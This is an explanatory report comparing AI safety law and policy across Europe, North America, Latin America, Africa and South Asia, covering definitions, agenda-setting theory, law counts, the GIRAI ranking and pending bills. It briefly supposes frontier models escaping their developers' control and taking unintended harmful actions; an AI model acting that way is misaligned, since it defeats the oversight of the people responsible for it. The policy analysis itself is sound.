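# Why AI safety policy debate is concentrated in some regions

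## What AI safety policy means and how an issue reaches lawmakers

AI safety policy consists of the laws, official guidance and public debate through which societies try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The attention that lawmakers and regulators give it, as seen in laws, bills, hearings, consultations and enforcement, differs widely between Europe, North America, Latin America, Africa and South Asia. The apparent size of the gap depends partly on which harms count as AI safety issues and partly on whether a strategy or an unpassed bill counts as action. Explaining the gap also requires explaining why some problems come before a legislature while others that are just as serious never do.

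### Two senses of AI safety

Almost everyone who uses the term "AI safety" means preventing harm from AI systems, but they differ over which harms. In the narrow sense, AI safety concerns severe risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model might escape its developer's control, for instance, or help someone build a biological weapon. In the wide sense, AI safety also covers everyday harms, such as a lending algorithm that discriminates, a cloned voice used in phone fraud, or a fabricated nude image of a classmate.

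*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the narrow sense to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that machines far more intelligent than people would pose to human survival. Engineers later turned that worry into a technical research programme. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the wide sense. They find that many researchers endorse a wide definition when asked but work as though the narrow one were true, giving little attention to bias, privacy and misinformation. This affects policy because a field's boundaries help determine who counts as an expert and whom officials invite to speak. Who may legitimately hold power over AI is a serious political question, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave it outside even the wide sense because it is not fundamentally about reducing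 harm.

Some definitions fall in between. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical review, includes risks to mental well-being, political systems and human rights under safety, but lists fairness, privacy and security under separate headings.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower than the European Union's AI Act. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must assess the risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and publish a summary when they release a model. The AI Act has a computing threshold one-tenth as high. Companies that follow its code of practice test their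 models for dangerous abilities and normally bring in outside evaluators.

Few places have laws on extreme dangers from AI. In January 2026, *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026) counted three: the EU, California and New York. Illinois has since passed one too. The AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* adds South Korea, whose AI Basic Act took effect later that January and has a part on frontier safety. Neither source lists a country in Latin America, Africa or South Asia.

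Laws against sexual deepfakes, fabricated images or videos showing a real person naked or in sexual acts without consent, follow a different geographic pattern. *Combating non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026), a guide from the IPU, the world organisation of national parliaments, features Mexico prominently. A campaign by women who had suffered digital abuse won a federal law there in 2021, with prison terms of three to six years for spreading intimate material without consent. In 2024 the Mexican parliament extended the law to AI-generated images. UN Women's *When justice fails* records that Brazil raised the penalty for using AI to inflict psychological violence on women in April 2025. India and Sri Lanka also appear in the IPU's list of relevant legislation, but this is weaker evidence because an offence such as voyeurism may not cover synthetic images.

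Europe looks less advanced on this measure. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise sexual deepfakes, but according to Fedorczyk's *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes*, many national criminal codes did not yet do so. In March 2026 a committee of Austria's parliament was still discussing a resolution asking the government for a clear legal basis. According to Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*, it became an offence in Britain only in February 2026 to create or request such an image even if nobody shares it.

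Which places appear active depends on how AI safety policy is defined. The EU, a few American states and South Korea have been active on frontier AI laws, while Mexico is ahead of Austria on deepfake laws. Regional differences remain even under the wider definition. Fewer than half of the world's countries have any law on online abuse, according to UN Women, and even fewer have one that covers AI deepfakes.

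Searching for the word "safety" does not solve the problem. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how governments dropped the word from official titles. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Over the same period, American states passed laws on the risks that the older titles referred to.

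### Binding law, soft law, strategies and bills

Binding law consists of rules that a court or regulator can enforce. For example, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including failing to follow its own published safety plan. Soft law consists of strategies, guidelines, principles and codes that nobody has to follow. Examples include the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 leading AI companies signed in May 2024, and the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021.

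A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for AI. It is usually soft law, and often focuses more on investment than on risk. As CSIS points out, America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". But the plan also recommends investing in research on controlling AI systems and in ways to evaluate them. An index that gives every country a point for having a strategy would score this plan the same as one that promised strict oversight.

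The number of bills is a fair measure of attention to an issue but a poor measure of protection, because a pending bill binds no one and may change a great deal or fail. Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, which Senator Karen Nyamu introduced in February 2026, would prohibit harmful AI-generated use of a person's image without consent. Michigan and Massachusetts were discussing frontier AI bills in mid-2026. California legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final text. An earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, reached Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it in September 2024.

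Passage does not settle the matter either. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the yearly independent audits in the Illinois law begin a year after that. (Those audits check whether a company followed the required procedures. They do not check whether its models are safe.)

The distinction between binding and soft law can be unclear in practice, because a voluntary document can carry considerable legal weight. Companies choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. A criminal statute, meanwhile, can have very little effect where the state lacks regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, money and legal powers to write and enforce rules. UN Women reports that most justice systems lack adequate resources for the digital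 forensics and cross-border work that a deepfake case requires.

### How an issue reaches lawmakers

Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process by which some problems come before lawmakers and others do not. The best-known account is John Kingdon's, which he published in 1984 after studying the United States federal government. Kingdon built on an older theory of organisations. In that theory, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises it, problems, solutions and decision-makers exist largely independently of one another and combine in unpredictable ways. Kingdon rejected the view that policy is made in an orderly sequence, in which politicians notice a problem, officials design several answers and a minister picks the best one.

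In Kingdon's account, a new policy requires three things to coincide, one of which is a recognised problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress in *Multiple streams analysis* that recognition does not follow any objective measure of a problem's importance. A scandal or disaster can bring a problem to attention overnight, but the attention soon fades unless the event confirms a worry people already had.

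A workable policy must also be available, usually before the scandal, because attention moves on within weeks and a proposal can take years of drafting, costing and compromise among specialists. Politicians may also keep their attention on a problem only when they know that somebody has an answer to it.

Finally, the political moment must give the people in power both a motive and an opportunity to act. An election, a change of government or a swing in the public mood can create such a moment. Kingdon called the brief period when all three conditions are met a policy window. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes how "policy entrepreneurs" use this window by spending time, energy and money to connect a solution they favour to whatever problem has caught attention.

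South Korea's response to sexual deepfakes in 2024 shows how quickly lawmakers can act when the public knows about a problem, there is already a law to amend, and the parties broadly agree. In August, journalists and the public learned of Telegram channels, one with a reported 220,000 subscribers, that circulated sexual deepfakes of students, teachers and soldiers. By the end of September, the National Assembly had amended the country's statute on sexual violence, raising the maximum sentence to seven years and making it a crime even to possess or view the material.

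In Maravia, an invented country, fraudsters clone the voices of pensioners' grandchildren to trick the pensioners into handing over their savings. Newspapers publish the recordings, and police report 4,000 cases in a year. At a parliamentary hearing, members of every party agree that something must be done. A policy is also ready, because two years earlier the central bank and a law faculty drafted a short bill that would require banks to delay unusual transfers and voice-cloning services to keep records of their users. A neighbouring country runs a similar scheme at little cost.

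But the political timing is bad. The government won office by promising technology jobs and is trying to attract an investor who may build a data centre. The finance minister fears that any law with "AI" in its title will scare the investor away. An election is five months off, and the opposition would rather campaign on food prices. No party gains from giving the bill time, so the speaker never schedules a vote. Then floods dominate the news, parliament dissolves and the bill lapses.

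Maravia has a finished draft bill sitting in a drawer, so it scores zero in a count of AI laws. A country where nobody has noticed the fraud also scores zero, as does one where officials have noticed it but employ no one who could draft a bill. A foreign government that lent out a legislative drafter might make a big difference in the last country, but it wouldn't help Maravia, which already has a draft.

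After a televised debate on violence against women, the Austrian member of parliament Meri Disoski received pornographic deepfakes of herself. The IPU cites the case as an example of how slowly a parliament can act even when its members widely acknowledge the harm, because supporters of a law still have to build a coalition to overcome political and institutional resistance.

Kingdon's account needs some caution when applied outside the country he studied. Researchers have applied it to at least 65 countries, according to Cairney and Zahariadis, but more often in the regions where AI legislation is also most concentrated. In articles from 2014 to 2022, DeLeo and colleagues found 120 applications to European countries and 80 to North American ones, compared with 38 for South America. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that scholars share Kingdon's terms without always meaning the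 same things by them. The account is more useful for asking what is missing in a given country than for predicting which countries will legislate.

Kingdon also assumed that solutions mostly come from within the country. Elsewhere, they often come from abroad and can suit local conditions poorly. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a study of Burkina Faso on the difficulty of carrying out national policies that came largely from international initiatives.

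### How policies spread between countries

Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from one government to others. The literature usually separates four routes.

Learning means looking at whether a policy worked elsewhere and adopting it if it did. Competition means responding to rivals for investment and trade. A government may hold back a rule for fear that companies will move next door, or adopt a common standard because it makes cross-border business easier. Imitation means copying a government because of who it is, with little regard for results. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) compares learning to avoiding a hot burner after watching someone touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) calls imitation "emulation" and describes it as a response to what seems appropriate.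 Pressure, which political scientists call coercion, comes from outside. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) describes powerful states and international lenders that threaten sanctions or promise aid to get the policies they want.

Shipan and Volden tested all four mechanisms on smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000, and found evidence for each. Smaller cities seemed less able to learn from others, more exposed to competition and more inclined to imitate. These findings are at most suggestive about small countries, because an American state can overrule a city by law, but no foreign government can do that to a sovereign country.

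The routes are also hard to tell apart from outside. An example is the Brussels effect, the tendency of European Union rules to change what companies do outside the Union. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* gives the EU's data protection law as a precedent for rules that begin in a small group of countries and then spread. A government might pass a similar law because it admires the results, wants easier access to European customers, wishes to look modern or is yielding to a trade partner, and the text of the law will often look the same in each case.

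### Five explanations for the uneven pattern

Accounts of why regulatory attention gathers in some regions fall into five groups.

- Debate follows AI companies and large markets, because lawmakers there have developers within reach and customers whom those developers cannot afford to lose.
- Many governments put economic development first, and have too little regulatory capacity to write and enforce rules on AI.
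- Powerful states and companies set the agenda, at international summits and elsewhere, and other countries' concerns receive less of a hearing.
- Debate depends on civil society (rights groups, unions, charities and think tanks), on the press and on public concern, all of which vary from country to country.
- Debate is in fact widespread, but much of it goes by other names, such as data protection, labour rights or online abuse, and so escapes anyone who counts only what carries the label of AI safety.

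## What counts of laws and country rankings show

All five explanations depend on the premise that attention to AI safety is uneven. The evidence comes mainly from counts of laws and from country rankings, and most of it puts Africa and South Asia behind Europe. It is much less consistent for other places. The United States comes first in a well-known count of laws but behind Colombia in a well-known ranking. Brazil has passed about an eighth as many AI laws as the United States but scores ten points higher in the same ranking.

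### Laws passed in G20 countries

For its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI counted the AI-related laws that national legislatures in the G20, a group of large economies, passed between 2016 and 2025. The United States passed 25 and South Korea 17. France and Japan passed 10 each, Italy 9, the United Kingdom 6, Germany and Russia 5 each, Brazil 3 and Australia 2. Argentina, Canada, China and India passed one each. The figure for Russia may be wrong, because the text beside the chart lists it among the countries with very few or no such laws. The chart has no bar for Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa or Turkey.

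Of the 96 laws counted, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and Germany passed 30, South Korea, Japan and China 28, and the United States and Canada 26. Latin America passed four, South Asia one and Africa none. By this measure, AI legislation is concentrated in East Asia as well as in Europe and North America.

The figures come from Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation and does most of its searching with software. According to a Stanford HAI appendix, an AI agent searches a fixed list of legislative websites for terms such as "machine learning" and "algorithm" in the local language. Google's Gemini model then classifies each result by whether it is legislation about AI. A second pass records details such as the law's number and whether it has passed, which helps remove duplicates and pending bills. Stanford HAI staff then check every remaining law.

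That last check can remove laws that don't belong, but it can't add laws the agent missed. This may be why Mexico has no bar on the chart despite its 2024 amendment on AI-generated intimate images, though it may instead be that Gemini did not class the amendment as AI legislation.

China's count of one law is also misleading, because the count covers bills passed by a legislature and probably leaves out rules issued by regulators. In March 2025, for example, Chinese regulators finalised mandatory rules for labelling AI-generated content, which Stanford HAI lists among the year's major events. The measure favours countries that govern AI through parliament over those that govern it through ministries and agencies.

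Most African and South Asian countries are missing from the chart because they don't belong to the G20. South Africa is the only African country in the group, and India is the only South Asian one. Kenya and Bangladesh would be missing even if each had passed a dozen AI laws. The G20's only Latin American members are Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, so the chart also omits Chile, Colombia and Uruguay.

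European Union law also seems to be missing. The EU is a member of the G20 in its own right, but it has no bar on the chart, and the description of the method mentions only countries. Including the AI Act would hardly change the order, though, because the most extensive AI law in Europe would count the same as a one-page amendment. If Stanford HAI credited it to each of the three EU countries on the chart, France would rise from 10 laws to 11, Italy from 9 to 10 and Germany from 5 to 6.

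Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the figures, cautions that each law counts once, however many provisions on AI it contains, and that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. A parliament that adds a sentence about deepfakes to five older statutes therefore scores five times as high as one that puts its bans, audits and penalties into a single statute.

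The laws also differ in purpose. America's Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and use. Each adds one to its country's total, so the chart counts laws about AI, only some of which aim to prevent harm.

The American total would be far higher if it included state laws. The states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025 alone, and California has passed 62 since 2016, more than twice the federal total. The AI Index's figures for all the states add up to 416. Stanford HAI found these laws by a different method, mostly by searching the final text of bills for "artificial intelligence", so the state and federal figures cannot simply be added together. Some of the state laws restrain regulators. Montana's Right to Compute Act, for instance, protects residents' right to own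 and use computing power without undue government restriction. Brazil, India and Mexico are also federations, but the AI Index has no matching count for their states.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) covers many of the countries that the law count leaves out. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa, released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria. The center hired one local expert in each of 135 countries, according to its announcement, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The experts gathered evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025 and produced more than 68,000 data points.

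The indicators are based on international commitments, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and can be compared between countries. They are grouped under AI policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions. AI policy includes laws, softer documents such as strategies and guidelines, and evidence that governments are carrying them out. Across the three headings, the indicators cover government use of AI in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety.

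The index covers more than AI safety, even in the wide sense. A government can improve its score by retraining workers or supporting technology in local languages, which may be good policy but is not primarily about preventing harm. Enabling conditions can also raise the score of a country whose rules are weak. Thailand ranks 60th with an overall score of 36.99 out of 100, according to a July 2026 article on the Thai news site posttoday. But it scores only 29.57 for AI policy and 19.55 for civil society engagement, so its enabling conditions must be raising the total.

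Scores are low nearly everywhere. The world average is about 35. In the index's own grouping, the Global North averages 55 and the Global South 27. Africa averages 22, the lowest of any region, and only six of its 39 countries in the index score above the world average. Scores can also vary widely within a region. In South-East Asia, according to posttoday, they range from 45.21 in Singapore to 11.71 in Myanmar.

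Between the first and second editions of GIRAI, the average number of topics that a country's frameworks (which can be laws, strategies or guidelines) cover rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. The Global South's average grew faster in percentage terms, by 88% against 35%, but the gap between the two regions widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

The growth figures need some caution because the two editions differed. The first covered 138 countries and jurisdictions, according to *global index responsible ai calls better human rights protections*, a page from IDRC, the Canadian agency that helped fund it. The second covers 135, and its researchers distinguished more sharply between having a policy and carrying it out. Some of the apparent growth might also come from more thorough searching. Each country had one expert, so a persistent researcher could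 make a government look more active than its neighbour.

The gap is wider for binding law. In the Global South, 78% of the cases in which a framework covers a topic are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. As a rough estimate, the average country in the Global South therefore has binding rules on about one topic (22% of 4.7), and the average country in the Global North has them on between six and seven (58% of 11.1). That is about six times as many, while the average GIRAI score in the Global North is about twice that in the Global South.

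Governments don't always act on the frameworks they have. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of those in the Global South. This gap is smaller than the one in binding law. The figures also mean that many governments in the Global North have yet to act on some of what they have adopted.

### Africa's enforceable rules

GIRAI lists 170 cases in Africa in which a framework covers one of the index's topics, and 21% of them are legally enforceable. That is about 36 cases across the 39 African countries in the index, or an average of 0.92 topics per country on which a court or regulator can enforce a rule about AI.

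The 36 enforceable cases can cover at most 36 of the 39 countries, so at least three countries have none. The real number is probably much higher, since some countries are likely to have several cases. There may also be fewer than 36 laws, because a statute that covers four topics counts as four cases. Most of the other 134 cases are strategies, guidance or draft policies.

Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) gives figures that look much worse, with fully binding rules covering only 4.68% of the African indicators and 79.5% having no specific regulation. The 4.68% is lower than the 21% mainly because it is a share of every topic in every African country, while the 21% is a share of only the topics that some framework already covers. If frameworks cover about a fifth of all topics and about a fifth of those frameworks are enforceable, enforceable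 rules should cover about 4% of all topics, close to Le360's figure.

Africa is near the Global South average on both parts of the calculation. Its countries have frameworks on about 4.4 topics each, compared with 4.7 across the Global South, and 21% of the cases are binding, compared with 22%. A shortage of frameworks therefore explains little of the gap between Africa's average score of 22 points and the Global South's 27. The rest probably comes from implementation, civil society engagement or enabling conditions.

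### How the order changes with the measure

European countries take 13 of the top 15 places on GIRAI, led by Norway with 74.66. The other two are Brazil, in 11th place with 63.3, and Chile, in 14th with 61.91. Both score well above Canada (55.17) and the United States (53.34). Uruguay also scores higher than Canada and the United States, and Colombia scores higher than the United States.

Slovenia, Latvia, Estonia and Bulgaria may rank high because the researchers credited the EU's AI Act to every member state, but the announcement does not explain how they treated EU law. They compared national approaches, so American state laws may have earned the United States little credit. New York's frontier AI law came too late to count, because the evidence stops in September 2025.

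In Asia, Japan leads with 55.66, followed by the Kyrgyz Republic, South Korea, Singapore and China. No South Asian country is in the top five, so India, Pakistan and Bangladesh can score no higher than China's 43.58. The announcement doesn't give their scores. India could be one point below China or 20, which would suggest very different levels of government action.

Nigeria leads Africa with a score of 45.93 and ranks 38th in the world, slightly ahead of New Zealand and Singapore and more than two points ahead of China. Whitehead (2026) notes in the headline of *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* that a high score is not the same as deploying AI. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a country protects people from AI, because countries earn points for strategies and favourable conditions too.

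The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research group, compares countries on AI policy and democratic values. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranks 80 countries, with Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in the lead. Canada is one of the leaders even though it has only one law in Stanford HAI's count and is below Uruguay on GIRAI. The table compares the three measures for some of the countries on which they disagree.

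| Country | AI laws passed, 2016–25 | GIRAI score, 2026 | Among CAIDP's five leaders, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 9 | 72.7 | No |
| France | 10 | 70.3 | No |
| Brazil | 3 | 63.3 | No |
| Chile | Outside the G20 | 61.9 | No |
| Japan | 10 | 55.7 | Yes |
| Canada | 1 | 55.2 | Yes |
| United States | 25 | 53.3 | No |
| South Korea | 17 | 47.7 | Yes |
| Nigeria | Outside the G20 | 45.9 | No |
| China | 1 | 43.6 | No |
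| India | 1 | 43.6 at most | No |

India does better on the *Government AI Readiness Index* (2026), which compares how prepared governments are for AI. The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* reports that India ranked 27th in the world and first in South and Central Asia, helped by new governance guidelines and nearly $1.3 billion for AI infrastructure. The Kyrgyz Republic is in the same region, so it must rank below India on readiness, even though it scores at least eight points higher on GIRAI. Someone could therefore cite one ranking to argue that India takes AI seriously, or the other to argue that it neglects AI governance.

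China's position is just as unstable. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) announces a governance index, released at the World AI Conference in July, that ranks the United States first and China second. The centre is Chinese, and its report praises China for balanced growth and for sharing the benefits of AI. GIRAI's makers call their index a research and advocacy initiative, and they checked its framework with groups that work on human rights. Two such organisations are likely to mean different things by good governance, so the claim that a country tops an AI governance index is weak unless the reader knows which index.

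Counting national strategies makes the regional gap look smaller. According to Stanford HAI, more than half of the strategies that governments adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. Countries with recent strategies include Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica. Stanford HAI adds that the data record what governments have published, not how well they have carried it out.

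The regional order partly reverses for rules about where data may go. By 2024, governments in sub-Saharan Africa had adopted 71 measures that keep data inside a country or restrict its transfer abroad. Europe and Central Asia had 66, Latin America and the Caribbean 36, South Asia 24 and North America 3. These totals are not adjusted for the number of countries, and sub-Saharan Africa has dozens while North America has a handful. Governments also adopt such rules for reasons that have little to do with AI safety, such as building up local industry. Still, the totals show that African governments write a fair number of binding rules for digital technology, which a count of AI laws would miss.

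None of these rankings measures AI safety in the narrow sense. GIRAI's trust and safety indicators come closest, and Le360 reports that Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria recently adopted measures related to AI safety. But the index does not single out severe risks from frontier models. The nearest thing to a narrow measure is the short list of places with frontier AI laws, all in Europe, the United States and East Asia. Regional concentration is most extreme on that list, which does not include Brazil or Chile, although both outrank the United States on GIRAI.

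## Where laws and bills stand in five regions

Brazil and Chile rank above the United States on GIRAI, but in December 2026 neither had a general AI law in force. Both had bills that sort AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, and Chile's government had just proposed replacing its bill with a much looser one. African and South Asian governments relied mostly on AI strategies and on data protection laws that cover some automated decisions.

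General AI laws are uncommon in large economies too. Cullen International, a firm that tracks regulation, compared 14 jurisdictions, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Brazil, India and South Africa. Only three had adopted comprehensive AI legislation. The other 11 had voluntary frameworks, sector-specific rules or proposals that lawmakers were still debating.

### Europe

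The AI Act is binding in all 27 EU member states and covers both frontier risk and everyday harm. Lawmakers adopted it in 2024, but its provisions take effect in stages, and some do not yet apply. The bans took effect first, in February 2025, and cover practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour, manipulating them in ways that cause serious harm, and using AI to read employees' emotions at work.

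Duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. A developer that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training material. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training exceeded the law's computing threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

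The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police. Their makers must check training data for bias, keep records and let a human oversee the system. Many of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Commission had argued that the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready.

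As a result, the EU's rules for frontier developers are taking effect before its rules for employers and lenders. A job applicant in Lyon rejected by a biased screening program cannot yet rely on the high-risk rules, although EU data protection law already limits fully automated decisions. Besides delaying rules, the Omnibus added a ban on "nudification" apps, which applies from 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

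Italy went further than the EU requires with Law 132 of 2025, which took effect that October and deals with everyday harm. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals must tell clients when they use AI, employers must tell workers, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI services. Judges must decide court cases themselves. The law leaves much of the detail to later government decrees and adds no duties for frontier developers beyond those in the AI Act.

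The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Regulators apply existing law on matters such as data protection and equality, and the AI Security Institute tests frontier models with their developers' agreement. The government that took office in July 2024 said it would seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models but has not passed any. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

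Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. There is a reasonable case for Burnham's sequence, since most frontier developers are based abroad and a British law alone might not change much of what they do. But a compact among G20 governments would probably be soft law. It would also need the agreement of Washington and Beijing, and nobody in Britain could enforce it until a bill followed.

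### North America

Most binding American rules on AI come from the states. The best known on frontier risk is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish risk assessments and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. In Illinois, the Human Rights Act has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI that discriminates against applicants or workers, and the state's newer frontier law will require yearly audits.

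Congress spent much of 2026 considering whether to override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would have overridden them for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. The bill would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

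None of this became law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

By early December the proposals in Congress had become much stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three of them: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

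The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three because it would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Both would leave testing to independent organisations. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before any use, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable if a model took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

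The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, and require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people directing them. No other bill they compare deals with that risk directly. The Act's weakness is that most of its measures, apart from emergency orders to halt a model, would start only after 18 months.

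The bills are unlikely to pass soon. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy, and the other two have none. Obernolte, who led the first FRONTIER Act, has not formally signed on to the new version. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Supporters can reintroduce the bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

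For now, US federal policy on frontier risk rests largely on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI and does not change any legal definition (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to apply.

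A voluntary agreement with the White House can still strongly influence what companies do. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that companies already seek approval before releasing a model. But a later president could drop the agreement without asking Congress, and people harmed by a model could not sue under it.

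Canada came close to a general AI law before the United States did. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have set requirements for "high-impact" systems and made it a crime to release AI knowing it was likely to cause serious harm. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended. Evan Solomon, whom the next prime minister appointed as Canada's first AI minister, said a few months later that the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

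The lapse left Canada with a voluntary 2023 code on generative AI for companies and a binding directive on automated decisions that covers federal departments but not businesses. Quebec's privacy law goes further by requiring businesses to tell people when a decision about them is made entirely by machine.

### Latin America

Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, has passed one house of Congress. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024, after a special committee had dealt with almost 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The bill ranks AI systems by their effect on human life and fundamental rights, using four risk levels that Vilela, a Brazilian columnist, lists as excessive, high, medium and low. The bill would ban systems at the excessive level, including weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention and software that predicts crimes. Developers of general-purpose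 systems that pose systemic risk would have to test for foreseeable dangers and document them before release. The bill therefore touches on frontier risk, but most of it concerns everyday harm.

The Senate softened the text before passing it. In November 2024 the senator in charge of drafting removed protections for workers at the request of the National Confederation of Industries, according to Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy group. The deleted passages dealt with mass layoffs and would have let workers help draft reports on how an AI system affects fundamental rights.

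The most disputed part of the bill concerns copyright and has little to do with safety. Companies would have to pay rights holders whenever they trained commercial AI on copyrighted works, which The Rio Times describes as stricter than the rules in the EU, Japan or the United States. Technology companies warn that developers would train their models abroad, undermining 23 billion reais ($4.1 billion) in government AI investment. Creators reply that without enforceable payment, AI companies will profit from their work without compensating them. The dispute may be delaying the bill's rules on hiring software and predictive policing.

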